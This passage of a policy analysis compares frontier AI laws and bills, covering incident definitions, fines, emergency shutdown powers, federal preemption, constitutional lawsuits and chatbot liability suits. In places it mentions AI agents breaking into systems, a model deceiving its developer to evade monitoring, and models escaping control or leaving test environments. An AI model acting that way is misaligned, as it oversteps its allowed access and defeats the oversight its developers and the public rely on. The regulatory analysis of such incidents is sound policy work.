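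The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. California's SB 53 counts the theft of model weights or a loss of control as an incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A break-in like those by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents may injure no one, so a developer could argue that the law does not require a report. The stronger argument for requiring one is that SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

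The Great American AI Act draft erred in the other direction by counting any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures". Every successful jailbreak is such a failure, so the government would have received an enormous number of reports. The FRONTIER Act drops that phrase and covers theft of weights and loss of control whether or not anyone is injured, but it does not define loss of control. After the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add language on containing models to the act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

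Some dangers build up before any incident. California and the FRONTIER Act therefore require large developers to submit a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. This may be among the most valuable duties in either text, because the most capable systems are often unreleased.

### What a violation costs

In the earlier example, an extra month of testing cost the developer $100 million in lost sales. If the developer's framework promises that testing, a fine deters the developer from skipping it only if the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it exceeds $100 million. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which would be too small even if detection were certain. New York and Illinois allow fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

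The FRONTIER Act also sets a penalty of $1 million per violation but counts each day separately, so a month's breach could cost $30 million. A court could also order the developer to comply. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the June draft with the state laws, suggests that a similar clause in that draft might be less stringent because it could cap a continuing violation at $1 million a day. But for a breach that lasts months, daily penalties seem likely to total far more than a single Californian fine.

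The AI Act caps the fine at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion of revenue, the maximum is $600 million, which would deter it from skipping the test even if the chance of paying were only one in five. The Commission gained the power to impose these fines on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties began. Models on the market before August 2025 must comply by August 2027.

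A statute can include sanctions other than fines. A large developer fears an injunction in the week of a launch much more than a $1 million fine, and it could lose customers over a published finding that it broke its own safety rules.

| Text | Whom it covers | Main duties | Incident deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP; further duties above $500 million annual revenue | Report on each new model; large developers also publish and follow a safety framework | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
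| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same lines as California | Much as in California, plus ownership filings by large developers | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315, enacted in 2026 | Same lines as California | Much as in New York, plus an independent audit of large developers | 72 hours | Up to $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Presumption above 10²⁵ FLOP; the Commission can add models; no revenue line | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, secure weights | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
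| China's Interim Measures | Public services that can sway opinion; no compute or revenue line | Security assessment and filing | No fixed number of days | Fines under other laws; suspension of the service |
| US FRONTIER Act, pending | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP; two higher tiers by revenue and AI spending | Model reports; framework and annual audit for large developers; licensed assessor for very large ones | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent death or serious injury | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for breaching an emergency order |

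### Stopping a release

According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination and expires after 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and expires after 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding. Each order must state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer can demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then challenge it in the federal court in Washington.

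The bill covers nearly everything missing from Lutnick's June letter, including the reasons, the expiry date and the route back to the market. It would also make these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. If it had been law in June, Lutnick might have needed a written finding, or he might have argued that his concern was foreign military intelligence and used export controls anyway.

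The trigger for the emergency power needs a tighter definition. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident has to involve help with weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks or serious crimes, or the model's escape from control. The bill defines an *imminent* catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". But a risk can be present for years before any harm is near, so read literally, the emergency power could apply to almost any model that poses a catastrophic risk. A better definition would require the harm, rather than the risk, to be imminent. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary for corporate risk managers, makes a similar criticism of several current proposals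 and adds that the shutdown procedure may be untested.

A bipartisan bill from Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would instead let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The European Commission can already require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

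Nobody can recall published weights, so an order against an open-weight model is fully effective only if it comes before release. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by treating the publication of weights as a substantial modification. A developer would have to publish a new transparency report before the weights or with them, but could still release both on the same day.

### The ladder of strictness

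The least intrusive of these powers and duties is disclosure, which lets a developer do what it likes as long as it publishes the required information truthfully. SB 53 and the RAISE Act go slightly further, because a company must also keep the promises it publishes. The next step is the required audit, which Illinois has adopted. The draft Great American AI Act also called for audits, by licensed auditors, of every developer with more than $500 million in revenue. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its treatment of state laws made it harmful on balance.

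A duty of care requires developers to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, whether or not anyone wrote those steps down beforehand. It covers dangers that the drafters did not think of, but developers can't be sure what will satisfy it until regulators or courts decide. The AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risks is close to this. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), relaying a Reuters report, describes a similar proposal that the Senate Republican leader John Thune, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in September. Their bill would make developers design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block an unsafe model, subject to a challenge in federal court. The negotiators had not agreed how far that power should go or who would run the tests, and had published no text.

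The next level of regulation is corrective orders. The FRONTIER Act reaches this level with its emergency power, although it mostly covers disclosure and audits. The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, which the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy outlined on November 19, also reaches it. The bill would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks, with civil penalties and a "targeted emergency authority" to stop dangerous models, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). It would let states set stricter rules. The sponsors were still asking for comments on the bill's text.

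The strictest option is to require approval before release, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025. Their bill would bar developers from putting an advanced system on the market until it met safety criteria in a testing programme run by the Department of Energy, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). China's filing system works in much the same way in practice, though it screens for different dangers.

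A power to block releases works differently from a requirement to approve them when the agency is slow. Under the Senate's idea, a model goes on sale unless an official acts in time, while under Hawley and Blumenthal's, it waits until an official is satisfied. A short-staffed office would therefore let dangerous models through under the first system and delay harmless ones under the second. Approval is the safer choice if a single release could do irreversible harm, but it needs an agency that can finish its tests in weeks. Without one, a blocking power with a fixed review period seems more realistic.

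None of the congressional proposals is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) recorded the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee and also referred to the science committee. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce their proposals. California may act sooner. In September, Newsom ordered officials to develop recommendations on mandatory independent verification, kill switches and wider incident reporting, and in November the state recommended baseline standards.

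### One model under seven texts

Suppose a developer trains a model with 500 billion parameters (weights) on 100 trillion tokens. The formula 6 × N × D gives 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹⁴ = 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is three times the American threshold and 30 times the European one. Suppose also that the developer has no affiliates and has had steady revenue of either $400 million or $600 million a year.

| Text | At $400 million | At $600 million |
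|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Model reports and incident reports | Also a safety framework and summaries of internal risk |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Lower tier, much as in California | Also a framework and ownership filings |
| Illinois SB 315 | Lower tier, much as in California | Also a framework, ownership filings and an independent audit |
| Great American AI Act draft | Model reports and incident reports | Also a framework and a licensed auditor |
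| FRONTIER Act | Large developer if it spent at least $1 billion on AI in 36 months | The same |
| EU AI Act | All systemic-risk duties, if it offers the model in the EU | The same |
| China's Interim Measures | Assessment and filing, if it offers a suitable public service in China | The same |

The fines in California's SB 53 apply only to large developers, so the company, with $400 million of revenue, has duties under the law but faces no fines under it for ignoring them.

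The result under the FRONTIER Act is the same in both columns. Three years of revenue comes to $1.2 billion or $1.8 billion, well above $50 million and well below $5 billion, so only spending can change the result. The training run takes about 208 million chip-hours with the chip used earlier, which performs 10¹⁵ operations a second at 40% of full speed. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that costs roughly $420 million. Salaries, experiments and failed runs could easily bring three years of spending to $1 billion. The company would then need a framework and an annual audit, but not a licensed assessor, even at the lower revenue.

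In Europe, revenue affects only the size of the fine. At $400 million in revenue, 3% is $12 million, so the maximum fine is €15 million. At $600 million, 3% is nearly equal to €15 million.

### Is compute a good enough proxy?

A compute threshold is probably not enough by itself. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that DeepSeek's models at the time fell below California's threshold, although CAISI had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar American models. Better training methods make this problem worse each year by reducing the compute needed for a given ability. If that compute fell threefold annually, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in two years, and the new model would be exempt under every American text.

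A company knows before training how much compute it will use, and an inspector can check the amount. A compute threshold is therefore a decent way to decide which companies must start testing, provided that somebody can correct the threshold.

The FRONTIER Act makes the mistake of letting the Under Secretary raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but not lower them. This protects smaller companies as ordinary models get bigger, but it doesn't address dangerous models that need less compute. In California, the Department of Technology will report each year from 2027 on whether the definitions need changing, but only the legislature can change them. The European approach looks better because the Commission can designate a particular model that falls below the threshold. A US version could let CAISI do this, with written reasons and a right of appeal.

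### Does disclosure change much?

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* acknowledges that SB 53 largely codifies what the major companies already claimed to do. Moses complains that developers' risk reports consistently understate threats and leave out important incidents. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups told Senate leaders that transparency will keep falling short without binding government standards and mandatory independent audits.

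On the other side, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that regulation should start with transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of SB 53 a year after it passed, describes the law as a way to gather the evidence that later rules will need. This argument has some merit, since detailed safety standards written in 2024 would have been designed for models that are now obsolete. But evidence accumulates only if companies describe comparable tests in comparable ways, and SB 53 lets each company choose its own tests.

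The compliance record is short. SB 53 has applied for less than a year, the RAISE Act doesn't take effect until January, and the Commission has had the power to fine for four months. In the best-known dispute so far, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of violating SB 53 with the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that because OpenAI had treated the model as High risk for cyber capability, the company's own framework required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions. OpenAI denied any violation, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also operate autonomously for long periods.

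SB 53 turned what would have been an argument about a company's blog post into a matter the state attorney general could take to court. But the case would depend on what OpenAI meant by its own sentence, a question that a clearer minimum standard would have avoided. Audits would also help, though not immediately. In June OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the blueprint's most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist.

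### Who can afford to comply?

Any fixed cost is easier for a big company to bear. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take 2.5% of revenue from a developer earning $400 million a year and 0.05% from one earning $20 billion. It is therefore reasonable to fear that safety law will protect today's leaders from competition, even if all its supporters are sincere.

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act reply that it would cover very few companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, said that tying coverage to AI spending confines the bill to "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte. This is a good answer for a startup that builds an application on another company's model, but it is less convincing for a developer with $400 million of revenue and $1 billion of spending, which would need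 the same framework and annual audit as companies many times its size.

Duplicate paperwork is the easiest cost to remove. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that the three state laws already let developers meet certain duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards. Approval before release is much harder to make fair, because a company with one product is less able to survive a long wait than a company with fifty. A legislature that requires approval should set a deadline for the agency and fund enough testers to meet it.

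## State or national rules, and challenges in court

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws, while Congress has produced only bills and drafts. Congress can still override a state law (called preemption), or a court can find that the law violates the Constitution. Anyone drafting a state bill has to plan for both.

### Floors, ceilings and freezes

Under the Constitution's supremacy clause, a valid federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can choose how far the override goes. A federal floor sets a national minimum and leaves stricter state rules in force. A ceiling stops states from going further than the national rule. A freeze, or moratorium, suspends the states' authority for a fixed period. It need not replace state laws with a federal standard, as the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, points out in *Moratoriums and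 Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*.

The deadline for reporting a safety incident is 15 days under California's law and 72 hours under New York's. If Congress set a floor of seven days, California's reports would have to arrive sooner and New York's deadline would stand. If it set a ceiling of seven days, New York would have to accept slower reports. Under a freeze with no federal rule, neither state could enforce any deadline.

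The Center for American Progress cites the Clean Air Act as a good example of a floor. The Act allowed California to set stricter vehicle standards, which more than a dozen other states adopted. But California needed a federal waiver to do this, and it recently lost that protection. A state's freedom to go further is much safer if it doesn't depend on a federal official's permission.

### From a ten-year freeze to a narrower ceiling

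The first attempt at preemption offered nothing in return. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, and Senator Ted Cruz wrote a Senate version. The moratorium would have blocked laws that restrict AI but spared laws that "facilitate" it. The Center for American Progress thought this distinction almost impossible to enforce consistently. To satisfy the Senate's rules for budget bills, Cruz tied the moratorium to federal broadband grants. He and Senator Marsha Blackburn then agreed to shorten it to five years, but Blackburn turned against the compromise, and in July the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Opposition was weaker than that vote suggests, since even the Center for American Progress, which wanted the moratorium to fail, blames its defeat on bad drafting and procedure.

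Republican leaders next considered using the annual defence bill to block state AI laws, and President Trump publicly demanded a single federal standard. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that the leaders dropped that plan too, and describes a $150 million lobbying fight over the states' power to regulate AI. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress again, this time for laws that would displace state AI laws that impose "undue burdens".

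The Great American AI Act draft, published in June, was the first of these attempts to pair preemption with substantial safety rules. For three years it would have displaced any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but it exempted generally applicable laws and rules about what happens after deployment. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the sponsors expected it to displace the three state frontier laws, California's law on disclosing training data, and part of its law on watermarks. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn the current floor into a federal ceiling.

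### Who should write the rules?

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, the narrower bill that followed in July, say they want to prevent a patchwork of state regulations (Office of Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). For frontier developers, this argument is fairly weak at the moment. The three state laws use the same compute threshold and mostly the same duties, so a company can follow the strictest version everywhere. The argument would be much stronger if, say, New York required its own licensed auditors and California its own tests before release, because a developer would then need several approvals for a single model.

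Interstate effects are a better reason for national rules. A developer trains a model once and sells it across the country, so a strict Californian law can determine what people in Texas can buy, even though they can't vote for California's legislators. A state with lax rules can also endanger other states, since cyberattacks can cross state lines.

National security is probably the best argument for national rules. Bullock argues that serious AI regulation will need expertise and resources that only the federal government has, and that it should start building them now because this takes years. Illinois's audit law, for example, requires auditors to follow "generally accepted" standards but gives no agency explicit power to write more detailed ones. Developers choose and pay their auditors, so Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause them the least trouble. The Commerce Department could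 write detailed standards, license auditors and revoke the licences of bad ones.

All this supports a federal law, but most of it doesn't require preemption. Federal minimum standards would build the same expertise in Washington while letting California require more. The remaining argument for preemption is political, because Republicans who want to get rid of state laws may refuse to vote for federal safety rules that leave those laws in place.

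States can also act sooner and give Congress provisions to copy. California enacted SB 53 about eight months before the Great American AI Act draft appeared, and Bullock notes that the draft copied some of SB 53's transparency provisions almost word for word. The Center for American Progress adds that disagreement can prompt Congress to act, as conflicting court decisions about online platforms did in the 1990s. There is still no federal substitute for the state laws, so displacing them today would leave developers with only the administration's voluntary framework, which mostly concerns cyber capabilities.

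A single national standard for catastrophic risk seems like the right goal, but only if equivalent federal duties are in force before the state ones end. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing, asked for this change to the FRONTIER Act, according to the Office of Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*.

### Bullock's objection

Bullock thought the draft Great American AI Act would do more harm than good because of its preemption clause. He would have accepted federal rules on transparency, audits and incidents replacing state rules on the same subjects, but he objected that the draft would displace far more state rules than that.

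One problem is that no existing preemption law uses the words "specifically regulating". Bullock thinks they are narrower than "relating to" but broader than "expressly regulates", the phrase in the federal law on spam email. A court would therefore probably look at what a state law does as well as what it claims to regulate. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs because in practice it regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law barred states from doing. By the same reasoning, a chatbot law that companies can obey only by retraining their models might count as regulating development, even if it mentions only the companies that operate chatbots.

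On this reading, the draft would almost certainly have overridden Texas's ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material and Colorado's rules on automated decisions. It might also have overridden many state laws on child safety and chatbots. This was bad policy and bad politics, because the draft offered parents no child-safety rules in return.

Bullock worried even more about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. He expected the risks to become harder to deny, so states could pass laws that had no chance in 2026. He also feared that Congress would settle for the 2026 framework indefinitely. The three-year limit weakens that second concern, because states would get their power back unless Congress renewed the freeze. But AI can change a lot in three years, and a state that could not act until 2029 might miss the period when its law would have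 helped most.

The disagreement is about how Congress would act during those years. Losing state laws matters less if an alarming incident would push Congress to strengthen the federal rules quickly, but its record so far gives little reason to expect that.

### What the FRONTIER Act would displace

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan rewrote the clause within seven weeks. As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors, set rules for their own purchases and enforce generally applicable laws. After the rewrite, Bullock called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", although he still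 saw flaws.

The new clause is narrower but has no expiry date. Its use of the word "new" is also unclear. It could mean obligations beyond the federal ones, or obligations that a state adopts after the bill becomes law, in which case SB 53 would survive. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan says the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, so the sponsors evidently mean to displace existing laws and should say so in the bill.

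The clause would block mandatory independent verification and wider incident reporting, two of the measures that California's Governor Newsom asked officials to study. He also asked them to study a kill switch, and California could argue that it may still require one because a kill switch is not a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. If that argument succeeded, the state could impose this fairly drastic duty even though it could no longer require an extra report. Developers would reply that the exception for state rules on deployment applies only if those rules place no substantive obligations on model development or release.

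States could still help enforce the federal law, because a state attorney general who opts in could sue under it. But if the US Attorney General sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to wait, so a slow federal lawsuit could delay the state's.

The bill also overrides state law on the liability of its licensed assessors. Nobody could sue an assessor over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. The plaintiff would have to prove that misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and an assessor that had followed the rules would by definition be protected. Assessors would instead have to be kept careful by the threat of losing their licences.

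| Proposal | State rules it would displace | For how long | What federal law would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget-bill moratorium, 2025 | Nearly all laws restricting AI | Ten years, later five | Nothing |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating" model development | Three years | Safety frameworks, audits, incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | No expiry date | Much the same, plus emergency orders |
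| Senate negotiators' draft, September 2026 | State AI laws, to an extent not yet public | Not yet public | A duty of care and a power to block unsafe models |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | None that set stricter rules | Does not apply | Safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, emergency power |

### After the November election

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks the election could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight.

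The new majority will control committees and decide which bills get a vote, so a bare freeze like the one in 2025 has very little chance. A federal floor isn't assured either. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and Trump, who wants state laws preempted, can veto whatever passes. Democrats also disagree among themselves. Trahan accepted preemption in exchange for federal safety rules, while Representative Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' AI commission, denounced "any and all efforts" to preempt the states (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*).

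Both approaches moved forward on November 19. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors published their outline, which would keep stricter state laws in place, and Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service). Any forecast this early is very uncertain, but a deal that combines strong federal duties with narrow preemption looks most likely to win both Democratic votes and Trump's signature.

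### The executive order and the task force

Trump had already tried to weaken state laws without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so he directed federal agencies to pressure the states. The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws and bar states with such laws from certain broadband money. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state ones. The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when federal consumer law overrides state AI rules.

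The Justice Department was the only agency with a March 11 deadline that met it. Jung reports that by late June the Commerce Department had not published its list or its funding notice, and the Federal Trade Commission had not issued its statement. The Federal Communications Commission could not start until the Commerce Department finished.

The Justice Department created its AI Litigation Task Force on January 9. Its memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), gives the task force the sole job of challenging state AI laws that are inconsistent with the president's policy. A judge can't strike down a law just because it conflicts with presidential policy, so the memo also lists legal grounds: the law may unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal regulations, or be otherwise unlawful. The second ground is weak against frontier safety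 laws because there are hardly any federal regulations for them to conflict with.

Lawsuits are also a slow way to overturn state laws, because each suit deals with a single statute. Jung, who works at the pro-market think tank TechFreedom and favours federal preemption, concedes that litigation alone will not stop states from regulating.

### Must a company describe its own model?

The case with the widest consequences concerns AB 2013, a California law in force since January 2026 that requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments (IAPP, *xAI v. Bonta*). xAI mainly argues that the law compels speech. It also argues that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague.

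The First Amendment protects a right not to speak as well as a right to speak, but governments routinely make companies disclose facts about their products. The Institute for Law & AI explains that under a Supreme Court precedent called *Zauderer*, a state can usually require companies to disclose "purely factual" and uncontroversial information if the state has a reasonable purpose. This lenient test is called rational-basis review. Under a stricter test, intermediate scrutiny, the state must show that the disclosure serves a substantial interest without burdening speech much more than necessary.

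On March 5, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013 because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that he did not declare the law constitutional. He applied intermediate scrutiny, and California wants the appeals court to use the lenient test instead. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that even if California wins, a stricter test gives companies a better basis for suing over every later disclosure law, and each suit costs money and time.

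xAI compares its training data to the recipe for Coca-Cola, while the law's supporters compare the summary to an ingredients label. Swift (2026) calls this the first constitutional challenge to a state AI transparency law to reach a federal appeals court. The court had not ruled by the end of July. The label seems the better comparison for a high-level summary, but it would be a poor one for a law that required a complete list of datasets.

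A recent Ninth Circuit ruling on climate disclosure gives a hint of how the court might allow some parts of a frontier AI law and block others. The court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked the reporting of indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk (Law360, *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*). Financial risk from climate change is harder to measure than purchased electricity because it depends on forecasts and contested judgments.

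SB 53 requires companies to report both facts, such as the date of an incident or the result of a test, and assessments of whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. The assessments are closer to the financial-risk reports that the court blocked, so they are probably more open to legal challenge. SB 53 reduces this risk by letting each company describe its approach in its own words. Stronger minimum standards would make the disclosures more useful, but they would also give companies more to object to.

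### Colorado and Minnesota

xAI sued Colorado on April 9 over its AI Act, which dealt with algorithmic discrimination. The Justice Department joined the case against the state two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed that day to pause enforcement, and three days afterwards the court blocked it. The legislature has since replaced the law with a lighter one, SB 189. Jung counts this as the task force's first victory. It was certainly a political success, but the state had stopped defending enforcement before the judge acted, so the case says little about how the constitutional arguments would fare in a contested trial.

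Equal protection is a particular problem for laws like Colorado's. The Fourteenth Amendment limits a state's power to treat people differently by race or sex, and a challenger can argue that a duty to prevent unequal outcomes pushes companies to treat people differently in this way. This argument has little relevance to a duty to secure model weights or report an escaped agent.

The dormant Commerce Clause could threaten any state AI law. The Constitution lets Congress regulate trade between states, and courts have inferred that states may not discriminate against that trade or burden it excessively, even when Congress has not acted. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the pork came from other states. California had lost the earlier pig case because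 Congress had written a preemption clause. Without such a clause, a state law that treats local and outside companies alike has a decent chance of surviving a challenge, even if it has effects across the country.

In Minnesota, xAI is challenging a ban on AI "nudification", which generates realistic intimate images of people from ordinary pictures. The penalty is $500,000 per violation. The company argues that the ban restricts speech because of its content and covers too much lawful expression. xAI asked for emergency relief nearly three months after the governor signed the law and three days before it took effect on August 1. The judge refused, then denied a preliminary injunction on September 4, citing the delay and the lack of irreparable harm. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes that the ruling did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the merits. xAI appealed the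 day of the ruling.

None of these three suits targets SB 53 or the RAISE Act. xAI has complied with SB 53 by publishing what Bullock calls a barebones safety framework, which is much cheaper than a lawsuit. A company seeking an emergency injunction against SB 53 now would also have to explain why it waited almost a year after the law took effect. The RAISE Act takes effect in January, so a challenge to it would not face that difficulty yet.

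### Writing duties that can survive

Duties about conduct look safest from legal challenge. A law that requires developers to protect their weights, run tests or keep the ability to shut a model down doesn't require them to publish an opinion, and a uniform rule for local and outside companies reduces the Commerce Clause risk. Duties to report facts to a regulator are probably the next safest. Duties to make public statements about uncertain future dangers are more open to challenge, and rules about what a model may say or depict are the most open, because a court may treat them as censorship.

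A legislature that wants a company's judgment about catastrophic risk could ask the company to publish its tests and results and to interpret them in a confidential report. It should also let companies withhold real trade secrets. The Institute for Law & AI calls such protections a safety valve against claims that the state has taken property, but warns that they can weaken transparency. A regulator should therefore be able to see the unredacted version and reject redactions that hide embarrassing results.

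Precise terms help against a claim of vagueness. A company can work out whether a threshold of 10²⁶ operations covers it, but the FRONTIER Act doesn't define "loss of control", so a company can't know whether to report an agent that left a test environment for ten seconds and did no damage. Drafters should also make each duty work independently, so that the rest of the law remains useful if a court blocks one part, as one did with California's climate rules.

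Replacing state rules with federal ones would remove the Commerce Clause problem but not the First Amendment one. Congress has no more power than California to compel speech, so a strict ruling on AB 2013 would also make it easier to challenge the FRONTIER Act's requirements to publish frameworks and model reports.

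## Using lawsuits to set standards of conduct

Courts can set rules for AI developers without waiting for a legislature. When a family claims that a chatbot contributed to a death, a judge has to decide what the developer owed them, and other developers will take the ruling into account. Most of the law involved is much older than AI. Federal preemption probably wouldn't block these lawsuits, since the FRONTIER Act would let states keep enforcing generally applicable laws.

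OpenAI is the main defendant. By December 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman was coordinating 33 suits against it in San Francisco, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Most concern suicides and delusions, which are very different from the catastrophes that frontier statutes address. But they raise some of the same questions a catastrophe case would, such as whether a model is a product and when a developer is responsible for what a user does.

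### How a case becomes a rule

A developer usually starts by asking the judge to dismiss the suit. The judge assumes that the facts the plaintiff alleges are true and decides whether the law would then provide a remedy. If the claim survives, both sides must hand over relevant evidence in a stage called discovery, and a jury may then decide what happened. Courts have to follow the rulings of an appeals court above them, but not a jury's verdict or another trial judge's decision. A firm legal rule about chatbots therefore has to come from an appeals court, which takes several years and happens only if the two sides don't settle.

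When many people bring similar claims, judges first try a few of them, known as bellwethers. Companies can use those verdicts to estimate what the remaining claims might cost, so they often change their behaviour sooner.

Social media litigation is the nearest precedent for lawsuits over AI. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. Her lawyers attacked design features, such as endless scrolling, rather than individual posts, because federal law shields platforms from most claims over what their users publish. The award is trivial for Meta, but hers was one of thousands of suits, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA*. At that size, 3,000 awards would total $18 billion. In August Meta settled with state attorneys general. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling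 Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) calls the settlement a landmark and suggests that it encouraged the states to pursue other technology companies.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

In a negligence case, the plaintiff must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it took less care than it should have, that this caused the injury, and that the law compensates injuries of that kind. To decide how much care is enough, American courts sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Under this formula, a defendant is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. In the earlier example, a month of testing cost $100 million and prevented $500 million of expected harm, so a developer that skipped it would be negligent, though the plaintiff would find it hard to prove that the expected harm was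 $500 million.

Under strict product liability, a company that sells a defective product must pay for the injuries the defect causes, however careful it was. In California, a plaintiff can prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or by showing that the design caused the injury, in which case the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Under the second test, it helps the plaintiff a great deal to point to a safer alternative, which for a chatbot could be a rival model that handles the same conversation better.

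A product can also be defective because it lacks a warning. The plaintiff must show that the company knew of the danger, or could have known given the science of the time, that ordinary users would not have recognised it, and that the missing warning contributed to the injury. A general notice that a chatbot can make mistakes probably doesn't warn parents that it may encourage a teenager's suicidal thoughts.

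OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from product liability law. The families reply that they are suing over design choices, such as favouring emotional intimacy over safety. If OpenAI wins this point, plaintiffs can still sue for negligence, but they will have to prove what a careful developer would have done.

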